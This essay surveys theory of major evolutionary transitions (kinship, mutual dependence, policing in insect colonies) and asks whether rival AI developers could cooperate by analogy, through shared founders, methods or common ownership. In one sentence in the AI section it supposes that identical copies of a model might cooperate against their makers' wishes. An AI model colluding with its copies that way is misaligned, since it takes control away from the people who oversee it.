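# Fraternal and egalitarian major transitions, and what they imply for cooperation among rival AI developers

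## What is a major evolutionary transition, and what are its two kinds?

A major evolutionary transition is an event in which units that once reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger individual. Every animal is the product of several such transitions. Genes joined into chromosomes. A bacterium settled inside another single-celled organism and became the mitochondrion, the compartment that supplies most of a cell's energy. Much later, cells that stayed attached after dividing became bodies, and some ants, bees and termites formed colonies in which most individuals never breed. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grouped these events together in a 1995 book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*.

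David Queller, reviewing the book in 1997, pointed out that there are two kinds of major transition. In a fraternal transition, the units are alike and related, like the cells of a body. In an egalitarian transition, they are unlike and unrelated, like the mitochondrion and its host. In *David Queller on individuality*, Herron traces the names to the motto of the French Revolution, whose remaining term, liberty, applies to organisms that live independently.

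Companies competing to build advanced AI, and the states behind them, face a similar problem. Each may gain if all cooperate, but may gain more by exploiting the others' restraint. We have to judge by analogy whether either biological route has a counterpart among them, and the analogy is only as good as our account of what relatives and strangers in nature needed in order to merge.

### Two conditions and two steps

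For Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, any change in how living things store and transmit heritable information could count as a major transition, so their list of eight included the genetic code and human language as well as multicellular organisms and insect colonies. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts critics' objection that the list lacked theoretical unity. Attention then moved to the cases in which free-living things became parts of a larger one.

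In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) define this narrower idea by two conditions. The first is mutual dependence: units that could replicate alone before the transition can replicate only within the larger unit after it. The second is that the group has little enough internal conflict that a biologist can treat it as a single individual that maximises its own fitness, meaning its success in leaving descendants.

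Neither condition is absolute. Evolution can undo even a very old dependence, as it did when some parasites of humans lost their mitochondria. West and colleagues therefore require only that the group's members could not replicate if it broke up. They also consider dependence only within a defined group. A male lion needs a lioness to mate with, zebras to eat and grass to feed the zebras, but lion, zebra and grass are not one organism. Some conflict can also remain, as long as it is small enough to ignore. In plants, genes outside the cell nucleus can make the plant male-sterile, which benefits those genes at the expense of the nuclear genes.

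In their account, the process has two steps. First, a cooperative group forms. Then the group becomes more integrated as its members take on different tasks, specialise until they depend fully on one another, and evolve signals that coordinate the whole. Members of different species are already specialised when they come together, but within a single species, division of labour evolves only after the group forms, so it cannot explain why the group formed.

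Biologists understand how groups form much better than how they transform. West and colleagues found almost no research on a central question, why an organism would lose an ability it needs to reproduce. Their main suggestion is extreme specialisation, and another is chance. In a small, asexual population of symbionts (organisms that live in close association with a host), mildly useful genes can disappear by accident. The host may then evolve to supply what is missing, so dependence can deepen even if neither side gained from the loss.

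Most cooperation does not lead to a major transition. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* spends most of its life as separate amoebae. When food runs short, the amoebae crawl together into a slug, which becomes a stalk topped with spores and looks like a small body. But the amoebae can go for many generations without forming one, and there is enough conflict among them for natural selection to favour cheats. West and colleagues therefore mark slime moulds as failing on both conditions. Legumes also fail on both, because they can grow and reproduce without the nitrogen-fixing bacteria, called rhizobia, that they house in their roots, and uncooperative strains of the bacteria persist. Vertebrates that breed cooperatively fail on both too, as do human societies by this reckoning.

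Other cases meet only one of the two conditions, which is good evidence that the conditions are separate. Colonies of social aphids have very little internal conflict, but their breeders can reproduce without the soldiers. In *Melipona* bees, the queen and workers cannot do without each other, yet 5 to 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, far more than a colony can use. In one species, the workers behead nearly all of these surplus queens within a day, according to Queller's lecture slides, *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*.

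### Queller's distinction, row by row

Queller set out his two kinds of transition in a table, which his slides reproduce in short form.

| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Cells in a body, individuals in a colony | Nucleus and organelles, genes in chromosomes |
| Units | Like, interchangeable | Unlike, not interchangeable |
| Reproductive division of labour | Yes | No |
| Initial advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
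| Control of conflicts | Kinship | Mutual dependence |
| Source of complexity | Epigenesis | Symbiosis |

The row on reproduction needs the most care, because the word "egalitarian" is misleading. It means that all the partners keep reproducing, whether or not one of them has the upper hand. A liver cell leaves no descendants outside its body, but the egg or sperm cells carry the same genes and can reproduce on its behalf. Unlike partners cannot do this for each other. In lichens, which are partnerships of fungi and algae, a fungal cell can never give rise to an algal one (Szathmáry 2015, *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*), so if the algae stopped reproducing, the lichen would end with that generation. Szathmáry counts the origin of plastids, the compartments that carry out photosynthesis, as an egalitarian transition, even though he writes that one cell "enslaved" another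 when he describes how some algae obtained them.

The initial advantages differ because fraternal transitions join like units and egalitarian transitions join unlike ones. Identical cells bring nothing new to one another, so the first benefit of grouping has to come from numbers or size. A clump of cells is harder for a predator to swallow and makes better use of the substances each cell releases. The cells specialize later. In an egalitarian transition, each partner can do something the other cannot, so they benefit from the start.

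Kinship restrains conflict among relatives, for reasons that Hamilton's rule formalizes. Unrelated partners need something else to restrain it. Queller names mutual dependence in his slides, while Szathmáry, summarizing the same scheme, names fairness in reproduction, meaning arrangements that keep one partner from multiplying at the expense of the rest. Genes on a single chromosome come close to this fairness because the cell copies them together, so none can easily be copied more often than its neighbours.

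The rows on advantage and conflict show that the greatest hurdle for relatives is finding an initial benefit in joining together, since they can control conflict fairly easily. Strangers benefit immediately, but conflict is their greatest hurdle.

The last row covers how complexity increases later. A body becomes more complex by epigenesis, in which cells with the same genes develop in different ways, while a partnership does so by taking in a member with different genes.

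### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard account of why kinship favours help. In its simple form, natural selection favours a costly act of help when

r × b > c

Here c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely than chance the two are to share a given gene. Clones have an r of 1, full siblings ½, and unrelated individuals 0. Selection therefore favours helping a full sibling only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. When r is 0, the left-hand side is 0 however large b is, so helping must bring the helper enough in return to make up for its loss. West and colleagues describe two ways this can happen between species. The partners' reproduction may be so closely linked that each benefits from helping the other, or one partner may reward cooperative partners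 and cut off the rest, which biologists call sanctions.

A helper in an insect colony often has a slightly different choice, between raising someone else's young and raising its own. Queller's form of the rule gives each side a relatedness of its own:

r_b × b > r_c × c

The first relatedness is to those who benefit, and the second is to those who bear the cost. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) applies the rule to a helper in a family group, where b is the number of extra siblings reared and c is the number of offspring the helper forgoes.

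Suppose a young female could either leave and raise four offspring, or stay and help her mother raise five more young than the mother would have raised alone (these numbers are invented). If those five are her full siblings, staying is worth ½ × 5 = 2.5 and leaving is worth ½ × 4 = 2, so selection favours staying. If the mother has mated with several males and the five are half-siblings, r is ¼, so staying is worth only ¼ × 5 = 1.25 and selection favours leaving.

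If the nest is so productive that a helper adds ten half-siblings instead of five, staying is again worth 2.5, and helping evolves. But conflict remains, because one offspring of her own still counts for as much to the helper as two half-siblings. She would therefore gain by replacing one of her mother's eggs with her own. If the siblings were full siblings, the swap would gain her nothing, because each would count for as much as her own offspring. West and colleagues conclude that satisfying Hamilton's rule is not enough for a major transition, and that a larger benefit cannot make up for lower relatedness. Helping can evolve under a wide range of conditions, but the near-absence of conflict requires much stricter ones, and among relatives it has come about only through clonal growth or lifelong monogamy.

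### Likeness and relatedness as separate questions

Queller's labels combine two properties, how alike the units are and how closely related they are. Later writers have tended to use only one. Szathmáry defines the types by like and unlike units, Bourke by related and unrelated partners, and *Individuality Through Ecology* by whether the units share a recent common ancestor or only a distant one. *Evolutionary Connectionism* keeps both properties, describing related individuals as "like kinds" and previously unrelated lineages as "unlike kinds". The choice makes no difference in the textbook cases, because bodies count as fraternal and mitochondria as egalitarian under either property. But separating the two properties gives four combinations, and biology has examples of each.

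| | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| **Like** | Cells of an animal; members of a honeybee colony (fraternal) | Unrelated ant queens sharing a new nest (neither type) |
| **Unlike** | Split lineages of *Hodgkinia* bacteria in cicadas (no settled label) | Aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria; the partners that formed the first cell with mitochondria (egalitarian) |

*Hodgkinia* is an endosymbiont, an organism that lives inside the cells of another. In many cicada species, a single lineage of it has split into several. *No Transcriptional Compensation for Extreme Gene Dosage Imbalance in Fragmented Bacterial Endosymbionts* reports that each new lineage carries a different subset of the ancestral genes, and that the lineages have the full set only together. They are close relatives, but none can reproduce on behalf of another, which is characteristic of an egalitarian arrangement. (Classifying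 them as egalitarian partners that are also close relatives is an inference from the paper's description.) The split also left some genes in only a small fraction of the cells and others in great excess, and the bacteria do not adjust gene activity to compensate. In this case, mutual dependence brought a disadvantage and no obvious gain in efficiency.

Units that are alike but unrelated fit neither of Queller's types. For example, newly mated ant queens of some species start a nest together, and in most of those species they later fight until one is left, according to *Fecundity determines the outcome of founding queen associations in ants*. Szathmáry's wording would class these queens as fraternal because they are alike, and Bourke's would class them as egalitarian because they are unrelated. But they lack the kinship that restrains conflict within a body, and because they all do the same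 job, none is indispensable to the others as an alga is to a lichen. The remaining explanation for their cooperation is that each queen benefits directly. *Cooperation among unrelated ant queens provides persistent growth and survival benefits* makes the theoretical point that gains in survival or productivity have to be strong enough to offset the disadvantages of cooperating with non-relatives.

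### How later authors have revised the scheme

Szathmáry kept the two types when he revised the theory twenty years after the original book, but he changed the list of transitions. He removed sex as a separate entry, arguing that mating pairs neither become parts of a higher unit nor produce new mating pairs. He added the origin of plastids. He also kept human society with language, and here he disagrees with West and colleagues. In his view, human society mixes fraternal and egalitarian features. Grandmothers who help raise their grandchildren resemble a caste of non-breeding workers, while language lets unrelated people negotiate a division of labour. He concedes that human groups are too short-lived for a major transition in a purely biological sense, and bases his case on culture. The dispute is still open. *Human societal development* discusses the suggestion, made by some scientists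 since the mid-1990s, that humans may be in the middle of such a transition now. By West and colleagues' two conditions they are not, or not yet, since people can and do reproduce after leaving the society they were born into.

The biologist Jacobus Boomsma proposes a more radical revision in a book that Bourke discusses. He argues that both types of transition share a lifetime commitment between two founding parties, whether these are the genomes of a host and its organelle, an egg and a sperm, or a queen and her only mate. In his view, transitions start only from groups that are already closed to outsiders' genes, and open societies, however elaborate, evolve along a separate path that does not lead to a transition. Bourke finds this unification powerful but thinks Boomsma plays down conflict, which existed in insect families from the start, for instance over which female would replace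 the founding queen.

Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, keep the two routes but give them plainer names. Genetically identical units "stay together", and unrelated, functionally different ones "come together". They focus mainly on how far a transition has gone, which they judge by whether the members function as one body and whether they form one line of descent. The squid *Euprymna scolopes* and the luminous bacteria it houses do neither, since each can live alone. A slime mould slug functions as one body while it lasts, but its amoebae have separate lines of descent. Aphids and *Buchnera* do both, because the bacteria pass from mother to offspring (vertical transmission). So do lichens when they reproduce vegetatively, with fungus and alga dispersing together. Wilmsen and Kost found no example of members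 that share a line of descent but still function separately. They suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that partners always come to function as one body before they reproduce as one.

Koonin (2026), in *The first major transition*, also keeps Queller's terms, but he thinks egalitarian transitions are more common, because he counts every mutually beneficial symbiosis, and these are everywhere. West and colleagues apply a much stricter test, which excludes the squid and legume symbioses, and they hold that transitions within species have happened more often than those between species. The disagreement is about what counts as a transition, and the stricter test is the better guide to what makes a merger permanent.

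The origin of life, Koonin's subject, gives some support for strictness. He treats the first cells as a union between simple dividing compartments and the genetic elements that multiplied inside them. He describes a computer model in which compartments with such elements compete against empty ones. When the elements copied themselves faster than the compartments divided, parasitic elements multiplied, used up the resources and died out along with their hosts, even where some of the elements had been useful. When the elements copied themselves once per division, the occupied compartments won, and only the helpful elements remained.

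## Why does kinship make groups of cells and insects so stable?

An animal's body grows from one fertilised egg by repeated division, and the daughter cells stay attached. The body is therefore a clone, in which every cell carries the same genes apart from copying errors. Relatedness between any two cells is 1, so Hamilton's rule, r × b > c, reduces to b > c. A skin cell therefore passes on more copies of its genes by working for the body whenever that work adds more to the reproduction of the body's eggs or sperm than the cell could have gained by breeding alone.

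The cells of a clone also have no other conflicts of interest. A cell's genes are passed on equally well whichever of its neighbours becomes an egg. A body has to divide its resources between staying alive and reproducing, and biologists sometimes call this a conflict between body cells and reproductive cells. Bourke objects to the word "conflict" because both kinds of cell do best under the same division.

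### Why a selfish mutant gains for only one generation

Copying errors can still threaten cooperation among a body's cells. Suppose a mutation in a growing body makes the cells that carry it take more than their share of places among the eggs or sperm. The mutant cells do well in that body because the cells around them still cooperate. But the next body also grows from a single cell. If that cell carries the mutation, so will every cell that grows from it, leaving the mutants no cooperators to exploit. The whole body then suffers from the lack of cooperation, and it has to compete with bodies whose cells all cooperate.

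Even in its one good generation, a mutant of this kind usually starts from a tiny share of the body. If u is the chance that a cell acquires the mutation in one round of division, and the body grows through d rounds, then mutants make up a share of roughly

u × d

of the final cells, as long as they divide no faster than the rest. Forty rounds produce about a trillion cells. With u at one in a million (an invented figure), only 40 cells in every million would be mutants at the end. For mutants to reach 1 per cent of the body in those forty rounds, u would have to be about one in 4,000.

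The first bodies had few cells, so their cells went through few divisions and had few chances to mutate. Bourke therefore treats conflict between cells as absent from the origin of multicellularity and as arising later, when bodies grew larger. A cancer is a lineage of mutant cells that divides faster than the rest. It normally dies with the body, but it can cause that death, so large animals need ways to suppress it. Bourke also describes a hypothesis that mutation explains why many animals set aside their reproductive cells early in development. On this hypothesis, a lineage that mutates less than the others stays closer to the original genes. The other cells are then on average more related to that lineage than to one another, so they do best by letting it reproduce for all of them.

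Clonal growth did not remove every conflict by itself, because genes within a single cell can also compete. Some copy themselves to other places on the chromosomes, and others get into more than half of the sperm. Bourke points out that cells had evolved controls on such genes before they formed bodies.

### Slime moulds, which gather instead of growing

In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose separate amoebae gather to form a body, about 80 per cent of the cells become spores and the other 20 per cent die to form the stalk. If the amoebae come from different clones, a clone can cheat by putting more of its cells into the spores and fewer into the stalk. Its descendants will gather with other clones again, so it can gain in every generation.

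Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, re-examined an experiment in which researchers founded 24 lines from one laboratory strain and put each through 31 rounds of growth and fruiting, about 290 generations. At the start of every round, they thoroughly mixed a million spores so that any new mutant would be among cells without the mutation. By the end, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor. On average, 31 per cent of the clones in a line could no longer form a fruiting body on their own, and in the worst line 69 per cent could not. In mixtures with the ancestor, spore production fell rapidly as the share of these clones rose.

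The clones might have lost the ability to fruit for an unrelated reason, such as an advantage in feeding as single cells. Walker and colleagues tested this with lines they kept from forming a multicellular body. Non-fruiting mutants hardly increased in these lines, so their advantage must have come from the multicellular stage, probably through cheating.

Biologists have not found clones in the wild that depend on others to build their stalks. Wild amoebae mostly gather with close relatives, so a clone that cannot build a stalk would usually have no other clone to build one for it. Such cheats may be at a disadvantage even when they have partners to exploit. Medina, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater*, found that the mixed fruiting bodies have shorter stalks and disperse their spores less well.

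Relatedness can also affect which strains predominate for reasons other than cheating. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains and kept twelve populations at high relatedness and twelve at low. A single strain took over all twelve high-relatedness populations, while three strains predominated in all twelve low-relatedness populations, and differences in cheating did not account for the contrast. The two experiments may have produced different results because selection had already acted against the worst cheats in the wild strains, whereas the laboratory lines kept producing new ones, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

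Slime moulds form groups when separate cells gather, but the cells can still live and reproduce alone. Gathering has evolved in many groups of single-celled organisms, according to *Group-selection via aggregative propagule-formation enables cooperative multicellularity*, yet it has led only to this facultative multicellularity. Obligate multicellularity has arisen only where daughter cells stay together after dividing, as in animals, plants, fungi and several groups of algae. The difference is odd if relatives mostly gather with relatives, because West and colleagues note that gathering can also produce very high relatedness.

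A likely reason is that some groups are still mixed even when average relatedness is high. Many cheats can exploit those groups yet build a normal fruiting body among their own kind, so they suffer no disadvantage there. Walker and colleagues cite a genetic screen that found over 100 genes whose loss seems to produce such cheats. In a body that grows from one cell, by contrast, all the cells are related, so a trait that helps only among unrelated cells cannot spread.

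### Insect families

Most insect colonies are families produced by sex, so cloning cannot explain their stability. Biologists call a species eusocial if some members of the colony help to rear the young of others instead of breeding. In the simplest case, a daughter helps a mother who has mated with one male for life. The young she rears are her full siblings, and her relatedness to them is ½, the same as to her own offspring. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, which makes her relatedness to sisters ¾ and to brothers ¼, but the average is still ½.

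When relatedness is the same on both sides of Hamilton's rule, it cancels and the condition is again b > c. Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, concluded that any advantage of helping, however small, is enough to establish a permanent worker caste, provided it lasts throughout the lives of whole generations of helpers. The large gains of colony life can come later. The parents' monogamy has to be lifelong, because later broods with a new mate would be only half-siblings of the helpers.

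In the 2000s, it was still an open question whether the ancestors of today's colonies were monogamous. The biologist E. O. Wilson had proposed that close kinship was a result of colony life and not its cause. In *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008) collected mating records for 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants and used their family tree to infer how their ancestors mated. In all eight independent origins of eusociality that they could examine, the ancestral queen had mated with a single male. Queens with more than two effective mates appeared only in lineages whose workers had already lost the ability to become the colony's main breeder.

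The first of these results is weaker than it looks. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* objects that if females in most ancestral species of the group mated once, the ancestors of the eusocial species would have done so whether or not it helped eusociality evolve. The same method would show that males came from unfertilised eggs at all eight origins, simply because they do throughout the group. The objection has less force against the second result, because common single mating among ancestors does not explain why heavy multiple mating evolved only after workers could no longer return to breeding on their own.

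In theory, monogamy strongly favors helping but isn't always necessary for it. In the model from *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, eusociality can evolve even when queens mate two or three times, if colonies are productive enough. At the productivity the researchers measured in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, however, it could start only if queens mated once. According to *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role*, monogamy helps if workers themselves give up breeding, but the number of mates has no effect if their mother imposes sterility on them.

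In a recent model of that second possibility, a mother underfeeds her daughters, and helping evolves among less closely related siblings. Boomsma (2025) replied in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* that the situations it describes have not occurred in nature. He has the better case on the historical record, but the model is still a reason not to assume that a worker's sacrifice is her own choice.

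### Workers that police one another

Equal relatedness to siblings and offspring determines whether a worker should help, but not whose sons the colony should rear. A worker ant, bee or wasp that has never mated can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. She is related to her own son by ½, to a full sister's son by ⅜ and to a brother by ¼. If the queen has mated with only one male, a worker would therefore prefer the colony to rear her own sons, then her sisters' sons, then her mother's, while the queen would prefer her own sons.

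When the queen mates with more males, a worker is less related on average to other workers' sons, because a half-sister's son is related to the worker by only ⅛. If two males father equal shares of the workers, the average is ¼, the same as a worker's relatedness to a brother. With more than two, it is lower, and workers do best by destroying one another's eggs and leaving the queen's, which biologists call worker policing. West and colleagues write that policing in the honeybee is so efficient that selection favours workers that do not try to reproduce at all.

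In this case, a fall in relatedness led to less actual conflict. This is consistent with the argument above because monogamy came first and produced workers that could not leave to start their own colonies. Multiple mating came later, and policing then restrained conflict among insects that already depended on one another. West and colleagues conclude that such repression of competition played only a limited role in fraternal transitions generally, with policing as an important exception.

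Biologists disagree about whether policing is enough to complete a major transition. Bernadou, Kramer and Korb (2021), in *Major Evolutionary Transitions in Social Insects, the Importance of Worker Sterility*, count a transition as complete only when workers are fully sterile. The species that meet this standard include one large family of termites and several genera of ants, but not the honeybee, whose workers can still produce males.

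### Did conflict matter at the start?

Boomsma argues that conflict plays almost no part in how transitions begin. He and Richard Gawne make the case at length in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return* (2018). In their view, a transition happens when workers become physically unable to mate, and it requires full siblings just as a complex body requires clonal cells. In both cases, individuals are as closely related to their siblings as to their offspring, so there is no conflict to resolve. They dismiss the idea that separate individuals could come together and gradually merge into a fraternal whole, an idea they trace to a remark by Henry Ford about teamwork. They see policing and similar controls mostly as later responses to queens taking several mates or colonies taking in new queens.

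They add that the remaining conflicts are over how a colony divides its resources among its young, never over how it obtains them. Honeybees may have different interests in who lays the eggs, but they all benefit from an honest dance that shows where the flowers are.

Bourke accepts the argument for clones but rejects it for families. In principle, a young female in an early colony had three choices to make, and equal relatedness removes conflict over only one of them. The values below apply to species in which both sexes have two parents.

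| Choice | Value of giving way | Value of breeding | Who disagrees with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and help, or leave and breed | Siblings, ½ | Own offspring, ½ | Nobody |
| Grow up as a worker, or as a queen | A sister's offspring, ¼ | Own offspring, ½ | Her mother and the adult workers |
| Leave her mother in place, or replace her | Siblings, ½ | Own offspring, ½ | Her mother, who would get grandchildren (¼) instead of offspring (½); the other workers, who would get nieces and nephews (¼) instead of siblings (½) |

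In a clone every number in this table would be 1.

The second choice may cause little trouble in practice, because adults that control a larva's food can decide what it becomes. Bourke's main example is replacing the queen. Early colonies were small, so a queen was likely to die while her daughters were still alive, and each daughter had few competitors for her place. We would expect a worker in that position to keep her ability to mate. Bourke argues that workers would have resisted permanent sterility until they no longer had a realistic chance of succeeding the queen, perhaps because colonies had grown too large. Anatomy offers some support for this view, since worker bumblebees still have the organ in which queens store sperm, and few lineages of ants have workers without ovaries. In Boomsma's account, by contrast, whole generations of helpers gave up mating together.

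Boomsma's requirement that the group be closed from the start would rule this out, since a daughter with no outside mate could not have replaced her mother. Bourke concedes that the insects' family tree gives Boomsma's view some support, but sees no reason why early workers could not have mated near the nest and returned, since females of many solitary species mate near theirs. The question remains unsettled. Even if Boomsma is right, there would still be conflict over who grows up as a queen, because that conflict can arise without an outsider.

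Bourke also has the stronger case against the claim that conflict never affects how a colony obtains its resources. Each larva that becomes a surplus queen leaves the colony with one fewer worker. Workers with a chance of laying eggs can change how much work they do, and some leave to lay in other colonies. In some bees and wasps, workers kill their mother. This has no counterpart in a body, because the other cells never gain by destroying the reproductive cells early.

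Both sides accept that relatedness must be present from the moment the group forms. Boomsma and Gawne cite a mathematical model in which groups that gather from separate members never become a single organism unless clonality is introduced from outside the process. It is not enough for members to recognise and favour their closer relatives. West and colleagues found that this ability played little part in fraternal transitions, because it is useful only where some members are more closely related than others, and those differences themselves cause conflict. Honeybee colonies hold together even though their queens now mate with many males, but this began only after workers could no longer replace the queen.

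## Are rival AI developers related in any sense that would help them cooperate?

In a body or an insect colony, one member gains when another does well, because the other carries copies of its genes. An equivalent of genetic relatedness between AI companies would have to make one company gain from a rival's success. Profit is the most convenient proxy for fitness, although some developers may care more about growth or a stated mission.

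Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, all use similar methods. Some share founders, former staff or owners, and some have accused rivals of training on their models' outputs. Of these links, only shared ownership gives one developer a stake in another's success, and the recorded shareholdings are too small and carry too few votes to encourage cooperation as kinship does.

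### Founders and descent

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI before he founded xAI. The founders took knowledge and habits with them, but this shared history doesn't give the companies the common interest that relatives have. An animal's offspring carry its genes, so their success spreads those genes even if parent and offspring never meet again. OpenAI, by contrast, gains nothing from Anthropic's profits unless it owns part of Anthropic. Former colleagues may trust one another more than strangers would, or less if they parted badly.

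Rival AI developers might cooperate more if their managers were kin. *Blood and Money*, a theory of family firms, assumes that relatives weigh one another's payoffs in proportion to their relatedness, as in Hamilton's rule. However, relatives also have less incentive to monitor one another, so managers divert more of the firm's money. But no two frontier developers are run by people who are closely related to each other.

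Companies also lack descent in the biological sense. The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) points out in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. He thinks AI could change this. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were all in portable AI systems, it could copy them into new settings and recruit new people there. Schönfeldt develops the same idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, and explains that companies rarely do this now because training people and transferring an organisation's structure take too many resources. Two copies of one such company would be relatives in something close to the biological sense. This is an inference, since both papers are concerned with the humans inside the company.

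Work applying transition theory to AI has so far typically dealt with partnerships between people and machines. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether humans might merge with AI systems, and Rainey's 2026 paper describes three ways this might begin. AI systems that do not reproduce could change which humans do well, AI systems that copy themselves could enter an egalitarian partnership with humans, or children could inherit AI systems derived from their parents'. None of these cases involves AI developers merging with one another.

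Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, comes closer, because he applies evolutionary theory to firms that use AI agents. He divides the change in average performance into a part due to selection between groups, such as firms, and a part due to selection among the members of each group. Selection between groups often favours cooperation inside them, while selection within a group may favour selfishness. On this account, competition between AI companies could strengthen cooperation inside each company, but it gives the companies no reason to help one another. They would have such a reason only as members of a larger group that competed with another, for example the developers of one country against those of a second. (This extension is an inference from Harré's framework.)

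### Why resemblance is not enough

Harré also treats a firm's routines as analogous to genes. If we take that literally, AI developers share most of their genes, because they train similar models in similar ways. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, in 2017, and nearly every developer now uses it. Spreading that widely would count as success for a gene, but Google earns nothing when a rival uses the transformer, and the main effect on Google was to equip its competitors.

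A gene for helping can spread even if helping leaves the helper worse off, but managers decide whether a company keeps a training method. They keep it because it serves the company, and they have no reason to care how many copies of it exist elsewhere.

Organisms can evolve to help others that are like them but aren't kin. Greenbeard genes direct help to anyone who carries the same gene, and Queller, writing in *In the Light of Evolution* (2011), distinguishes this "kind selection" from kin selection. The likeness has to be in the gene that causes the help. The equivalent among companies would be a policy of helping every company that has the same policy, and the policy would have to spread because of that help. Shared training methods don't qualify because they don't cause companies to help each other.

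Resemblance can also make cooperation harder, since companies with similar products compete for the same customers. In *A Tale of Two Networks*, Ederer and Pellegrino (2025) mapped how similar US public companies' products are and how much their owners overlap, and found little correlation between the two. So a company can closely resemble a rival without having any stake in it. Training a model on a rival's outputs is an extreme case, because the new model may become a cheaper substitute for the one it imitates.

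A developer can run thousands of copies of a single model at once, all with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), so the copies are clones, as alike as the cells of a body. Whether they would cooperate with one another, perhaps against their makers' wishes, is an important question, but answering it wouldn't show whether the maker of one model would help the maker of another.

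In the grid of likeness and relatedness, rival developers therefore belong with the ant queens that share a new nest, as alike but unrelated.

### A share in a rival's profits

Money can link two companies that have no other tie. An investor with shares in both earns from both, and may not want either to profit at the other's expense. Economists call this common ownership. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, in *Common Ownership in America*, set out the theory, which goes back to the 1980s. It supposes that a company's managers try to maximise what its shareholders earn from all their holdings, and that some shareholders have more influence than others. For company A with a single rival B, this amounts to maximising

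A's profit + λ × B's profit

The profit weight λ is the value A puts on one dollar of B's profit relative to one dollar of its own. It is 0 if A ignores B's profit and 1 if A values B's profit as much as its own, as it would after a merger. λ is a ratio of two sums. The numerator is the sum, over all shareholders, of each shareholder's influence in A times that shareholder's stake in B. The denominator is the same sum with stakes in A in place of stakes in B.

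Suppose A can do something that costs it c and benefits B by b. Its managers' objective changes by λ × b − c, so they should do it if

λ × b > c

This is Hamilton's rule with λ in place of r. Suppose a developer could hold back a model for more safety tests. In invented figures, the delay would cost it 2, after counting any benefit to itself, and would spare its rival a loss of 5, perhaps because an accident would drive customers away from the whole industry. Holding back is worthwhile only if 5λ is greater than 2, so λ must exceed 0.4. If λ were 0.3, the developer would give up 2 for something its shareholders valued at 1.5.

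A λ of ½ is a weaker tie than a relatedness of ½. Because a company always values its own profit at 1, λ corresponds to a worker ant's relatedness to her siblings divided by her relatedness to her own offspring. That ratio is 1 in a monogamous colony and ½ in a colony of half-siblings, where plenty of conflict remains.

Votes affect λ as much as shares do. Suppose a fund owns 20 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, and thousands of small investors own the rest. If influence is proportional to shares, the small investors have almost no effect on λ, which is about 0.04 ÷ 0.04, or 1. If a founder owns another 30 per cent of A and none of B, λ falls to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.09), or 0.31. If the fund's shares in A then lose their votes, the fund has no influence over A and λ falls to 0.

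### Do managers act on profit weights?

Backus and colleagues calculated λ for every pair of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The average rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017, mostly because more investors bought broad index funds. At 0.7, the restraint in the example would easily be worthwhile. But they calculated these figures from shareholdings, assuming that influence is proportional to shares, and not from how companies behaved.

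Backus and colleagues doubt that managers behave this way. In some pairs of companies λ is above 1, so one company should want to hand its own profits to the other. Taken literally, the theory implies that over 10 per cent of the companies were doing something of this kind by 2017, which the researchers find unrealistic.

Evidence from prices is mixed. Earlier studies of banks and airlines suggested that common ownership raised prices, but the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Common Ownership Study Overview* (2025) reports no statistically significant positive link in any of 52 US industries between 2000 and 2023. Prices are only indirect evidence, though, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does Common Ownership Raise Antitrust Concerns?* (2025) noted that direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour was still missing.

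Sweden's old legal cartels have since supplied some evidence. *Common Ownership and Collusion* (Abraham, Ederer and Marvao, 2026) could cover all of them, not only those that regulators had caught, because companies registered them openly. Companies with higher profit weights were more likely to join a cartel, and their cartels lasted longer. However, the link was concentrated in pairs where the company with the stake joined a cartel and its rival did not, so the help went mostly one way, from the cartel member to the outsider. A likely reason is that outsiders benefit from a cartel's higher prices, and a company minds this less if its owners share in the outsider's profits.

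The Swedish companies also reduced their profit weights immediately after a cartel broke up. A worker ant cannot become less related to her sisters after a quarrel, whereas investors can sell their shares.

Managers' pay may conflict with their shareholders' interests. *Executive Incentives Under Common Ownership*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the share of companies that pay executives more for outperforming rivals rose from under a third in 2010 to nearly two-thirds in 2021. It also found that the three largest asset managers, which own shares in most big companies, tend to support the practice. An executive with such a contract earns less when a rival does well, as if λ were below 0.

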